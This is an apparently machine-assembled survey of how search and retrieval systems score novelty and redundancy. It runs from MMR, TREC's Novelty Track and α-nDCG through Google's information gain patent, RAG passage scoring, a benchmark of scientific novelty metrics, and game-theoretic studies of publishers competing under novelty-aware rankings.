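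MMR can also demote the original instead of the copy, because it does not consider which page was written first. If a copier tunes B to the query until its relevance reaches 0.91, B takes first place and the score of A, the original, drops to −0.025. This would probably happen often, because merged pages like NAVER's tend to rank above their sources, and MMR would then treat the sources as redundant.

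Carbonell and Goldstein had in mind readers who want to avoid repetition that isn't meant to deceive. Five undergraduates compared MMR with a standard ranking without knowing how either worked, and four chose MMR for their final search task. The students preferred MMR for exploring a subject and plain relevance for looking more closely at related documents. Carbonell and Goldstein therefore suggested starting a search with λ at about 0.3, then refining the query and raising λ to about 0.7.

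Five students are too few to prove much, but MMR did well in summarising, where it picks sentences instead of pages. In a government-run evaluation of 15 summarising systems in May 1998, Carbonell and Goldstein's system produced the most useful summaries for a given query, though summary lengths varied between systems. The benefit was clearest when summarising several news stories at once, because they repeat the same background.

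### The TREC Novelty Track

News stories have dates, so it is easier to tell which report came first. From 2002 to 2004, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used news articles to test how well programs detect new information. The test, called the Novelty Track, was part of TREC, the institute's long-running series of search evaluations. Each program received a topic and a series of articles divided into sentences, and had to mark every relevant sentence that contained information not given earlier in the series.

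Soboroff and Harman (2005), in *Novelty Detection*, explain that they used sentences rather than whole documents because nearly every document contains something new, especially in news. This is a problem for any search engine that judges whole pages, because a reworded article with one extra detail technically counts as new.

In the first year of the Novelty Track, the human assessors, whose choices served as the correct answers, marked only about 2% of sentences as relevant and nearly all of those as new, so there was almost no repetition to detect. *Overview of the TREC 2003 Novelty Track* (Soboroff and Harman, 2003) describes the changes for the second year. The organisers had the assessors write 50 new topics and choose 25 articles for each from three news agencies. They also put the articles in date order instead of order of relevance, because early reports tend to give the background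 in full and later ones only summarise it.

Fourteen groups entered the final round (Soboroff, 2005, *Overview of the TREC 2004 Novelty Track*). Most of their programs treated a sentence as new if it was unlike the earlier ones. On average, the programs marked 41% of all sentences as relevant and new, while the human assessor marked 8.4%. Part of the difficulty was identifying which sentences were relevant. In articles about the arrest of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, for example, words like "Pinochet" and "torture" appeared almost everywhere, but few sentences were about the arrest.

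Even when the programs were given all the relevant sentences, most did barely better than a program that called every one of them new, which would have been wrong about 60% of the time on a typical topic. One of the more discriminating programs, from Columbia University, looked mainly for words that had not appeared before. A paraphrase is full of such words, so this program would probably have mistaken a reworded sentence for a new one.

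People did not agree on what was new either. A second assessor judged every topic, and in 2004 typically chose 35% of the sentences the first had marked as new, down from 56% in 2003. For one 2003 topic with 1,220 sentences, one assessor found 752 new ones and the other found 48, mostly because they disagreed about which sentences were relevant. A program trained to imitate one reader's judgments of what is new may therefore serve another reader badly.

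The track also assumed that the articles were true, which was reasonable for reports from the Associated Press, the New York Times and the Chinese agency Xinhua. A false sentence would have counted as new if no earlier article contained it.

### Scoring a list for novelty: α-nDCG

Clarke and colleagues avoided the question of what is new in general by first listing what a searcher might want to know. They call each item on the list a nugget, which can be a fact or something else a searcher might need, such as a company's home page. Assessors then record which nuggets each document contains. The gain of the document in position k is

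G(k) = sum over all nuggets i of J(k, i) × (1 − α)^r(i).

J(k, i) is 1 if the document contains nugget i and 0 otherwise, and r(i) is the number of higher-ranked documents that also contain it. With α at 0.5, a nugget is worth 1 the first time, 0.5 the second time and 0.25 the third. Clarke and colleagues interpret α as the chance that a document marked as containing a nugget really does. A repeated nugget keeps some value because the assessor may have been wrong about the earlier documents.

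Like ΔNDCG@5, the measure gives lower positions less weight by dividing the gain at position k by log₂(1 + k). It adds up the results and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order. The resulting score, α-nDCG, is 1 for a perfect list.

Clarke and colleagues give the example of a search for "Norwegian Cruise Lines" in a collection of newspaper articles. The nuggets are the answers to six questions, such as which company tried to take over the cruise line in 1999 and what its private island is called. The top three articles in the BM25 ranking all concern the takeover. In the best order, the second article answers two other questions and the third names the island.

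| Position | Divisor | Gain in BM25's order | Gain in the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Total after division | | 2.44 | 3.76 |

The score is 2.44/3.76, or 0.65. If repetition carried no penalty (α = 0), BM25's list would score 0.83.

The penalty can change which search methods look good. Clarke and colleagues tested a common technique in which the engine adds words from its top results to the query and searches again. Across 75 topics, this improved scores when α was 0 but not when it was 0.5, presumably because the second search had found more documents like the first ones.

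An invented story gets no credit under this measure unless it contains one of the listed nuggets, so the list protects against fabrication. But a true discovery missing from the list gets no credit either. Someone also has to write a list for each topic, which is feasible for 75 test topics but not for billions of search queries.

Clarke and colleagues also concede that repetition can be useful because it may make a reader more confident in a fact. This is a good reason not to set the penalty too high, but only when the sources are independent. The formula treats two newspapers that each called the cruise line the same as two language-model rewrites of one press release, though only the newspapers confirm each other.

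Researchers still use α-nDCG, and now also apply it to the passages that a language model receives as evidence. The metric compares a ranking with the best possible order, which can take impractically long to find because the value of each document depends on those above it. The standard software instead picks the most valuable remaining document at each step. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *When Greedy Is Sorting*, checked this shortcut on 198 queries from official tests held between 2009 and 2012, and proved that it had reached the best possible total for 189 of them.

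### What Google's patent covers

*Contextual estimation of link information gain* (2022), a patent by Victor Carbune and Pedro Gonnet Anders that Google applied for in 2018, describes an information gain score. The score estimates how much a document would add for a particular user who has already seen certain other documents on the same topic. In the patent's example, it runs from 0, for a document with nothing new, to 1, for a document that contains only new information.

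The method divides documents on a topic into those the user has seen and those the user has not. A machine-learning model receives a numerical summary of each group's contents and estimates a score for every unseen document. When the user reads one, it moves to the seen group, and the model scores the remaining documents again.

In the patent's main example, a user asks for help fixing a computer and reads a guide to software faults. Of the three remaining results, another software guide gets a low score, a guide to both software and hardware gets a higher one, and a guide to hardware alone may get the highest. If the user asks for more, the hardware guide can come next, even though it was last in the original ranking.

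A document has no fixed score because each user has read different things. Before the user has read anything, the engine either computes no scores or gives every document the same one, so the score cannot usefully affect the first list of results for a new search.

Carbune and Anders mostly had automated assistants in mind, especially ones that speak. Listeners cannot skim an answer, so repetition wastes more of their time than it would on a screen. In one example, the assistant reads out two possible causes of an error message. When the user asks what else it could be, the assistant finds a document that lists one of these causes and a new one, and reads out only the new one.

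The patent's score would not protect original authors. If a user opens a machine-written rewrite first, the original article adds nothing new and scores near 0. The score also involves no fact-checking. The inventors suggest training the model on ratings by people who read two documents and estimate how much they learned from the second. A made-up cause of the error message would look like new information to most of these raters.

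### What marketers made of it

Search marketers have turned the patent into a much broader theory that Google ranks pages higher for containing information that competing pages lack. An early source was Go Fish Digital's *Ranking Search Results based on Information Gain Scores*, by Bill Slawski, who specialised in reading Google's patents. Slawski explained that the score depends on what a searcher has already seen, a condition the broader theory leaves out, but he also wrote that pages with higher scores may rank above pages with lower ones.

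Search Engine Journal's *Google's Information Gain Patent* responds to a claim on social media that information gain had been a significant factor in a recent Google update. It notes that the latest version of the patent, granted in June 2024, uses "automated assistant" 69 times and "search engine" only 25 times, and concludes that the patent has nothing to do with ordinary search results.

This corrects the marketers but slightly overstates the point. In one method claimed in the 2022 patent, the user opens a link from a page of search results, returns to the list and finds different results, possibly without the page just read. The main claim of the 2024 version doesn't mention an assistant. The claimed method begins with a query and a ranked set of documents, shows the user the most relevant one, and reorders the others by what they add to it. Ordinary search could use the method, but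 only after the user has seen a document.

It is unknown whether Google uses this score, because a company can patent an idea and never build it. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who directs search optimisation at the Telegraph newspaper, acknowledges this in Search Engine Journal's *How Google May 'Understand' Unique Content*. He still believes that Google rewards originality, but cannot tell whether it does so through this score or indirectly, through readers' behaviour. He cites two names from Google's systems, OriginalContentScore and contentEffort. The second is a language model's estimate of the effort behind an article.

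Those names are better evidence for the marketers' theory than the patent is, since they describe a page's own qualities rather than one reader's history. But they don't show how much weight, if any, Google gives these signals. Google's spam rules cover pages that add no value, but Google could demote obvious copies without rewarding every new detail. Clarkson-Bennett suggests that as little as a 10% difference could decide a page's success, but he offers no measurements to support this.

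### Information gain for language models

Researchers who work on chatbots use "information gain" in yet another sense, to mean how much a passage helps the model that writes the answer. A chatbot that looks things up can read only a limited amount of text for each answer, so poor passages crowd out good ones. *Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual relevance scores are a weak guide to the quality of the final answer. When the model receives several passages, better relevance scores can even go with worse answers, because the passages repeat or mildly contradict one another. On five sets of questions, filtering out the passages that helped the model little gave better answers for the amount of text it had to read.

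*InfoGain-RAG* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou and Peking University, gives an exact definition of usefulness. The researchers take a question with a known answer and measure how confident a language model is in that answer, with and without a document:

gain = confidence with the document − confidence without it.

If a document raises the model's confidence in the right answer from 0.30 to 0.85, its gain is 0.55. If the model's confidence was already 0.90 and the document raises it to 0.92, the gain is only 0.02, however good the document is. A misleading document that lowers this confidence has a negative gain.

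The researchers computed this for documents retrieved for 110,000 trivia questions. About 70,000 documents were very helpful, with a gain above 0.5, while about 150,000 were clearly harmful, with a gain below −0.2. Another 1.2 million made almost no difference. The researchers then trained a small ranker on a sample of these documents to predict the gain for new questions without being given the answers.

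The table shows how often the open model Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly with plain retrieval, with the new ranker, and with GTE, a ranker about 20 times larger.

| Questions | Plain retrieval | GTE ranker | InfoGain-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 59.9% | 73.4% | 76.3% |
| NaturalQA (questions put to Google) | 40.3% | 53.9% | 58.1% |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 34.0% | 49.5% | 51.4% |
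| FM2 (checking claims) | 73.6% | 80.4% | 83.4% |

The gains over plain retrieval were large and appeared with all 18 language models in the comparison. GTE was slightly ahead in a few cases.

None of this measures originality, because the definition compares each document with having no document at all. Ten copies of one helpful page would all get the same high gain. A page with a real discovery would get no gain if the discovery had no bearing on the question. The researchers also acknowledge that the measure cannot detect factual errors. A false document lowers the model's confidence when the right answer is known, but on a live question the ranker can use only the text.

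*OptiSet* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to novelty because it scores whole sets of passages. Twenty passages can form about a million sets, too many to try, so a language model splits the question into smaller ones, picks passages for each, and then discards those the combined set doesn't need. To train the system, the researchers measured how much each set helped a model produce the known answer.

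On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require several facts, the trained system answered 25.6% correctly using an average of 2.5 passages, compared with 17.6% for simply taking the top three passages. The difference is only ten answers, but the trained system also did better on three other question sets.

A passage that repeats another is of little use to such a system, so it makes sense to drop copies. But if an article and its machine-written rewrite both contain the answer, the system can use either, so it may keep the rewrite instead of the original.

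## Can a program recognise originality? A test of ten novelty scores

Ranking by novelty needs a program that can tell how much a document adds to others. Such a program is hard to test because people disagree about what is new, as the assessors in TREC's Novelty Track did. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested ten novelty scores for scientific papers without using human labels. They changed the earlier papers that each score used for comparison and checked whether the score moved in the right direction.

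### Three rules for a novelty score

Liu and Zhai call the collection of earlier papers the pool. They argue that a sensible score should follow three rules:

- It should fall when the pool covers more of the paper's content.
- It should rise when the pool becomes less relevant. A paper on drug discovery should look newer beside papers on computer vision than beside other papers on drug discovery.
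- It should fall when the pool becomes more recent, because later papers are more likely to contain similar ideas.

Each test compares two scores for the same paper, so nobody has to decide how novel the paper is. A novelty score could follow all three rules and still be a poor way to judge papers, partly because none of the rules concerns truth.

Liu and Zhai tested 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research, and drew the pools from collections of about 1,200 to 1,900 papers per area. A score passed a test on a paper only if it moved in the right direction, so it failed if it stayed the same. A score that moved at random would pass about half the time.

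### Planting copies and scattered claims

To test the first rule, Liu and Zhai added to the pool either an exact copy of the paper or a paraphrase that a language model had written with new words and sentence structures. They also had a model split each paper's title and abstract into about seven claims and reword them, then planted each claim in the abstract of a different paper in the pool, starting with the most similar one. Planting a quarter of the claims therefore meant adding about two sentences, each to a different abstract.

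The table shows how often eight of the scores fell as they should.

| Score | What it measures | Exact copy | Paraphrase | A quarter of the claims scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin | Distance to the closest paper | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| RND | How empty the space around the paper is | 99% | 97% | 53% |
| SemNovel | Distance to nearby papers on a two-dimensional map | 43% | 40% | 51% |
| FastTextLOF | How isolated the paper's title is | 52% | 50% | Not tested |
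| NovaScore | Share of the paper's claims missing from the pool | 73% | 49% | 43% |
| AI Scientist judge | A language model's verdict after searching the pool | 70% | 73% | 50% |
| RAG-Novelty | A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | 28% | 26% | 24% |
| ARC | Overlap of keywords and title | 100% | 60% | 2% |

### What the embedding scores miss

The first four scores in the table use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a dense retriever uses to compare texts. Only Yin and RND reliably detected a copy. SemNovel computes a new map for every pool, so its distances shift even when the papers hardly change, and FastTextLOF uses only titles.

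Yin and RND did much worse when the claims were scattered. Yin uses only the distance to the closest paper, like the penalty in maximal marginal relevance, so a claim planted anywhere else does not change its score. The score stayed the same for 34% of the papers and rose for only 1%.

The size of the drop matters more for ranking than how often the score dropped. When every claim in a paper was planted somewhere in the pool, the paper still kept, on average, about 90% of its novelty score under Yin (0.206, down from 0.230) and 96% under RND. When Liu and Zhai put all the claims into one paper, Yin's score fell by only 19%, because that paper also had its own content. Planting another paper's claims in the same places left both averages unchanged, so the scores were responding to the claims' content.

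A test with real disputes gave a similar result. Liu and Zhai found 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had named an earlier work as a reason to doubt a paper's novelty. Adding that work to the pool lowered Yin's score in only 25% of cases and RND's in 34%. The named work was typically the eighth-closest paper in the pool. Liu and Zhai calculate that a score based on the 20 or so closest papers would have taken it into account more than half the time.

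### Scores that use language models

NovaScore has a language model split the paper into claims and check whether the pool already contains each one. This is the right approach to scattered claims, and the score fell by almost the same amount on average whether the claims were spread out or together. But the average drop was only 8%, and the score often rose instead. NovaScore also missed 27% of exact copies.

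RAG-Novelty failed because it retrieves the ten most similar papers but gives the language model only their average similarity and average date, along with the title and abstract of the paper under review. If the ten papers have an average similarity of 0.70, replacing one of similarity 0.70 with an exact copy raises the average to just 0.73. The rating stayed the same for more than half the papers.

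The other two systems give no score, so Liu and Zhai tested them differently. One has a language model compare papers in pairs and pick the one that a leading conference accepted. A paper usually lost rank when Liu and Zhai added a copy of it, but adding an unrelated paper lowered its rank about as much.

OpenNovelty did best. It checks each of a paper's contributions against the pool and writes a report that cites earlier work. On 100 papers from two areas, it found every exact copy and at least 96% of the paraphrases. When the claims were scattered, it pointed to a planted paper in 76% to 78% of cases. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools. It used about half a million tokens (word fragments) per paper.

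Most of these systems ran on small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models might do better. RAG-Novelty would still fail with a better model, because it never gives the model the retrieved papers.

### Relevance and time

Yin and RND easily passed the simplest test of the second rule. When Liu and Zhai replaced the pool with papers from a distant field, both scores rose for at least 99% of papers, and the AI Scientist judge's score rose for 89%. In a harder test, they removed only the works that a paper cites, and Yin's score rose for just 59% of papers. This test is closer to the judgement a search engine needs, because the most similar documents matter most.

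The rule about time was the hardest to satisfy. Liu and Zhai sorted each pool by date and split it into four equal parts, and no score fell steadily from the oldest part to the newest for more than 24% of papers. They also compared each paper with work published after it, which should have absorbed some of its ideas, but no score reliably fell. Yin's was slightly higher against the later papers (0.259) than against the newest earlier ones (0.252). Liu and Zhai suspect that the scores mostly reflect changes in a field's language, which differs more from a paper's the further one looks before or after its publication.

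### Why agreement with reviewers misleads

Researchers usually test a novelty score by comparing it with expert ratings. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, asked its reviewers to rate novelty in 2022 and 2023. Liu and Zhai took the 100 papers rated highest for technical novelty and the 100 rated lowest, using only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed. RAG-Novelty's ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers', where 1 is perfect agreement. No other score in the test had a correlation above 0.18.

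The system that ranks as the best judge of novelty by this measure cannot recognise an exact copy. Liu and Zhai ran two checks. In the first, they looked only at accepted papers, and the correlation vanished. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 88 of the 89 accepted papers came from the high-novelty group, which left little difference in novelty to detect.

The other check is much more convincing. Liu and Zhai gave RAG-Novelty the literature summary of a different, randomly chosen paper, and the correlation was still 0.68. The model was evidently rating the title and abstract alone. Its ratings also predicted fairly well which papers the conference had accepted, so it had probably learned to recognise strong papers, which reviewers tend to call novel.

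The same problem affects novelty scores trained on acceptance decisions. *NoveltyRank* (Yan, Li and Feng, 2025) treated papers accepted by leading conferences as novel and randomly chosen papers as not novel. A small model trained on these labels picked the accepted paper in 75% of pairs, compared with 58% for GPT-5.1, which had no such training. But the small model may have learned to recognise polished abstracts rather than novelty.

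### Language models as judges of novelty

Language models without special training tend to overrate novelty. In the NoveltyRank test, GPT-5.1 labelled 98.6% of the accepted papers novel, but it classified only 24% of all papers correctly because it also labelled most of the others novel.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with human experts. Language models proposed hypotheses from the research puzzles in recent papers, and 5,259 of the papers' authors rated them. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the language models used as judges scored nearly everything somewhat above the middle. The model judges, word-sequence measures and embedding distances all did little better than chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated more novel.

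Training a model on the scientists' preferences helped. It then predicted the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time in biology and 64% in the social sciences. Bao and colleagues point out that conference reviewers agree with one another on only 61% of comparisons, but those reviewers were judging whole papers, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

The judges in this study also rated machine-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. On a nine-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the machine-written hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the authors' 4.36. The scientists rated only machine-written hypotheses, so the survey could not show whether the judges were right.

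*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares the research question behind each of 50 published papers with the best of five questions that GPT-5.5 wrote from the same background literature. Two experts, who did not know which question was GPT-5.5's, and two language models chose the less obvious question in each pair.

| Judge | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
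|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 39 | 7 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 28 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 41 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 26 | 15 |

The experts agreed on only 60% of the pairs, but both clearly favoured the authors' questions overall. They found many machine-written questions narrow, like small variations on a background paper. A score based on embedding distance would have missed this too and favoured the machine-written questions, because the authors' questions were on average closer to the background papers.

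A search engine that used a language model to identify original pages could therefore reward machine-generated content, much as dense retrievers with source bias do.

### Is machine-written text less novel?

Some researchers measure novelty by counting word sequences that do not appear in a large collection of text. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) compared fiction, poems and speeches with 900 million web documents. Its score rises with the share of words that are not part of any longer phrase found in those documents. Professional writers and historical figures scored 66% higher on average than models such as GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In fiction, the gap grew from 52% to 103% when close paraphrases also counted as matches.

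Those models are now old, and the result does not hold everywhere. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) used OLMo, a model whose training data is public. In the lines of poetry OLMo wrote, 71% of the five-word sequences did not appear in that data, compared with 36% in human-written lines. In solutions to practical problems that called for an unusual use of everyday objects, the figures were 56% for OLMo and 60% for people.

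A new word sequence is also not necessarily a good one. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers judge expressions in human- and machine-written fiction. An expression counted as creative if it was both original and sensible in context. Among the quarter of expressions with the most unusual wording, the writers judged about 91% not creative. One expression with very rare wording, from GPT-5, described someone praying "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs".

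Comparing texts by meaning avoids mistaking a paraphrase for something new. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of all the training data of some small open models for passages with similar meaning. When the models were given the opening of a human text to continue, they produced text about as novel as the human writing, or slightly less so.

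One of their examples shows how an error can pass for novelty. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, one model answered that it is not harmful, which was very similar to its training data. Another version of the model said that gum can block the digestive system, and this answer scored as far more novel. The reference answer was that gum passes through, but the automatic check counted both answers as correct.

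Human and machine-written texts may differ more in their claims than in their wording. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) scores how unusual the claims in an essay are. Human essays averaged 0.170 and machine-written ones 0.037, although their arguments were about equally complex in structure. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for borrowed ideas in 50 machine-written research documents. They judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it, and automatic plagiarism detectors missed the borrowing.

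### What carries over to web pages

The benchmark contains only scientific papers, and nobody has run a comparable test on the web. Still, the scattered claims resemble an article assembled from many sources, like the pages in the NAVER experiment. Every fact in such an article may already be online, but no single page contains them all. A score based on the closest page would probably rate the article as mostly new. However, NAVER's model combined pages that all answered the same question, so its articles may be closer to their sources.

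The good results for copies and paraphrases are more encouraging, because shingles miss reworded copies. But the benchmark only checks whether a paper's score falls after someone plants a copy. A search engine has one score per page and must decide whether that score is low enough to indicate copying.

Checking claims one by one handles stitched articles better but is expensive. If tokens cost 10 cents per million, the half a million that OpenNovelty uses would cost 5 cents a page, about three times as much as having a language model write the page. An engine could limit the check to pages that already rank high. It would also need to define claims differently. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* describes a similar checker for research proposals that sorts claims into problems, methods, resources and results, but a restaurant review consists mostly of opinions and prices.

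Liu and Zhai also did not test the scores against attempts to deceive them. They planted only claims from real papers, and none of the authors had written their abstracts to fool a novelty score.

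## When publishers compete under a novelty rule

Web publishers, unlike the writers in Liu and Zhai's benchmark, can adapt to the program that scores them. They can search for a query, read the top-ranked page, and revise their own before the crawler returns. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) gave this situation its name. Researchers treat it as a game in which publishers are the players, revisions are the moves, and the ranking determines who gains. A ranking rule therefore influences what people write as well as what searchers see. The main studies come from one group at the Technion, an Israeli university, and share many authors.

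### What ranking by relevance does to the supply of pages

Ranking pages by their probability of being relevant, as the classic theory of search recommends, serves readers best when the set of pages is fixed. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) proved in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* that this can fail once publishers react to the ranking. In their example, a page has several sections, some with information found nowhere else. If the page ranks low for a popular query that matches its ordinary sections, the publisher may delete the unusual ones to make the page fit that query better, and readers looking for the rare information lose it.

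The simplest version of their model shows how variety can disappear. Suppose two thirds of searches concern one topic and one third concern another, and two publishers each write one page on one topic. If both choose the popular topic, each comes first for half of its searches, which is a third of all searches. A publisher that switched to the neglected topic would also get a third, so neither has a reason to switch. If both stay, the third of searchers interested in the other topic find nothing.

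In this version, no ranking rule has a better worst case than relevance ranking. But relevance ranking is no longer always best when a page can cover two topics, or when publishers write better on some topics than on others. In some of these cases, an engine serves readers better overall if it sometimes picks the first result partly at random, even though some queries get worse answers.

### Writers copy the winner

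*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) describes a ranking contest among 52 students in a course on search. It covered 31 queries and ran for eight rounds, usually with five students per query. In each round, a student submitted a text of up to 150 words. The students then saw the ranking and their rivals' texts, and could revise their own. High ranks improved their course grades. The students did not know the ranking method, which combined fit to the query with measures of text quality. The method put exact copies last but allowed partial copying.

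The losers gradually imitated the winners. Raifer and colleagues studied texts that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning. In features such as the share of query words they contained, these texts had moved towards the earlier winners, whether their values had started higher or lower. When a new text took first place, a program picked it out from the previous losers about 75% of the time, compared with 24% for a random guess. The program had no information about the ranking method and used only how each text had changed and how similar it had become to the last winner.

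Copying the last winner makes sense for a writer who does not know the ranking rule. Suppose a page's score rises as its author adds query words, peaks, and then falls as the page starts to look like spam. The last winner is the best available clue to where the peak lies. Raifer and colleagues proved that a loser who moves towards the winner minimises his worst possible regret, which is the gap between what he earns and what he could have earned had he known the rule.

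Economists call such imitation herding, and it can spread bad pages as easily as good ones. In the contests behind *Driving the Herd* (2021), Goren, Kurland and colleagues planted texts in first place that were either irrelevant to the query or covered only one side of it. The competing students' texts took on the same faults. The researchers worried that publishers would exploit this. A spammer who gets one page to the top, for example through a link farm, could lower the quality of other people's pages.

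### The same contest with novelty added

Mordo, Reinman and colleagues (2025), in *Search results diversification in competitive search*, tested whether a novelty rule reduces herding. Forty students competed for seven rounds over 15 commercial queries, with four students to a query. Each query had two separate contests. One ranked texts only by a dense retriever's relevance score. The other used maximal marginal relevance, which also penalises a text for resembling one ranked above it, and gave relevance and novelty equal weight. The students did not know there were two rules. All the students on a query started from the same relevant text.

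The table gives the average similarity between texts competing in the same round, and between successive winning texts by different students. A value of 1 means two texts are identical by that measure.

| Measure of similarity | Competing texts, relevance only | Competing texts, with novelty | Successive winners, relevance only | Successive winners, with novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contest's own dense retriever | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
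| Another neural network | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Words, weighted by rarity | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Share of words in common | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

By the two word measures, the competing texts became about a fifth less alike. The ranking always listed all four texts, so the difference came from what the students wrote, not from which texts the rule selected. Based on judges' ratings, the two rules did not differ significantly in how well they ordered texts by relevance. The texts remained very similar under both rules. A contest with four writers and a shared starting text is also much narrower than the web.

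Texts that lost first place also tended to fall further under the novelty rule. Under relevance ranking, 26% of first-placed texts fell to second in the next round and 3% fell to third. With novelty, 11% fell to second and 23% to third. Mordo and colleagues explain that when a close imitation takes first place, the rule penalises the old winner for resembling the new one. So the rule discourages copying in general but hurts the original author when a copier succeeds.

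Mordo and colleagues asked the students not to use AI tools. Language models have since become competitors. *RLRF* (2025) describes training agents for competitive search on a ranker's feedback. Such an agent can try far more revisions than a student.

### Variety or stability

A competition is in a stable state, or Nash equilibrium, when no publisher can gain by changing their page while the others keep theirs. Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) asked in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* whether competition reaches such a state under rules that reward variety.

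In their model, people who type the same query want different things. Suppose some people who search for "coffee maker" want prices and others want cleaning instructions. A page's position x runs from 0, if it is only about prices, to 1, if it is only about cleaning. Its fit to a searcher who wants position a is

s = 1 − (x − a)².

Publishers know the ranking rule, can write a page at any position, and can revise it for free. The engine fills the list one place at a time, always choosing the page with the highest value of

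λ × (average fit) + (1 − λ) × (what the page adds to those already listed).

Reinman and colleagues study two ways to measure what a page adds. The coverage rule, xQuAD, takes the page's fit to each searcher, multiplies it by 1 − s for every page above it, where s is the higher page's fit to the same searcher, and averages the results over searchers. A page gets little credit for serving people whom earlier pages have already served. The novelty rule, xMMR, measures how much the page's fit to the various searchers differs from that of the most similar page above it. Under both rules, a publisher's payoff is the value his page adds for readers at its place in the list.

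The coverage rule can lead publishers to produce identical pages. If half the searchers want prices and half want cleaning instructions, every publisher does best with an even mixture of the two. The first such page has a fit of 0.75 for every searcher and leaves both groups equally underserved, so the same mixture is also the best page for the next place in the ranking. A second publisher earns 0.19 by copying it but only 0.125 by writing purely about prices. Readers would be better off with one page on each subject.

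Under the novelty rule, a publisher who copies a page and ranks below it earns nothing, so any stable state must consist of different pages. A stable state always exists with two publishers but may not with three, and Reinman and colleagues give an example without one, which they checked partly by computer. Encouraging variety can therefore lead publishers to keep revising their pages indefinitely.

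### Three publishers who never settle

The coverage rule can also prevent stability when the groups are unequal. Suppose three quarters of searchers want prices, one quarter want cleaning instructions, and λ is 0.5. The publishers are A, B and C, and ties go to the earlier letter. Reinman and colleagues suggest thinking of this tie-breaking order as an outside signal such as PageRank.

A's best page is at 0.25, which guarantees first place whatever the others do. For a page at x competing for second place, the ranking score and the payoff are

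score = 0.398 + 0.391x − 0.594x²

payoff = 0.047 + 0.281x − 0.188x².

The score is highest at x = 0.33, but the runner-up's payoff is highest at 0.75. A already serves the price searchers well, so the runner-up earns most from the cleaning searchers, while half the score still depends on average fit. B and C each want second place at 0.75, but a rival can always take second place by moving slightly closer to 0.33. The table shows their best replies when they can move in steps of 0.01.

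| Move | B's page | C's page | Second place | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 0.93 | B | 0.152 | 0.012 |
| C moves just below B | 0.75 | 0.74 | C | 0.020 | 0.152 |
| B copies C and wins the tie | 0.74 | 0.74 | B | 0.152 | 0.020 |
| C moves down again | 0.74 | 0.73 | C | 0.021 | 0.152 |
| 81 moves later | 0.33 | 0.33 | B | 0.119 | 0.039 |
| C gives up on second place | 0.33 | 0.93 | B | 0.119 | 0.064 |
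| B goes back to its best page | 0.75 | 0.93 | B | 0.152 | 0.012 |

After 86 moves the publishers are back where they started. Reinman and colleagues proved that no other set of positions is stable either. B never writes anything new on the way down, because it can copy C's page and rely on its own better standing. A human publisher would soon tire of rewriting a page for a brief advantage, but at a cent or two per revision a program could continue indefinitely.

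Reinman and colleagues' remedy is to rank pages by the payoff itself, so that each position goes to the page that earns most in it. They proved that a stable state then always exists, because publisher A can choose the best page, B can choose the best page given A's, and so on. In simulations with two to ten publishers who improved their pages one small step at a time, the competition always settled. If the payoff is based on novelty, the pages in the stable state are all different.

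With the coverage payoff, a stable outcome can include identical pages. In the example, A settles at 0.25 and B at 0.75, and C's best page is then an exact copy of A's, with a payoff of 0.029. Such copies seem to be rare, since the pages were all different in 99% of the researchers' simulated cases.

The guarantee assumes that publishers earn exactly what their pages add for readers. A site funded by advertising earns money from every visit, even when the reader learns nothing new. Real pages also compete for many queries at once, and *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) found that there may then be no stable state, even when relevance alone decides the ranking.

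### Competing for citations in AI answers

Publishers now also compete to be cited by chatbots. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot's answer as a blend of the pages closest to the question and the language model's prior. A publisher's payoff is his share of the citations, minus a penalty that grows as his page moves away from what he originally wanted to say. When he revises the page, he also shifts the answer that it must resemble.

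If the chatbot cites only the page closest to its answer, some of these competitions have no stable state. Sharing citations smoothly according to closeness usually led to stability in simulations, but did not guarantee it. Among the methods studied, only a narrow family that shares citations by a linear formula did. Stable methods sometimes served readers and publishers considerably worse than unstable ones, so stability alone is a poor goal for a chatbot's designers.

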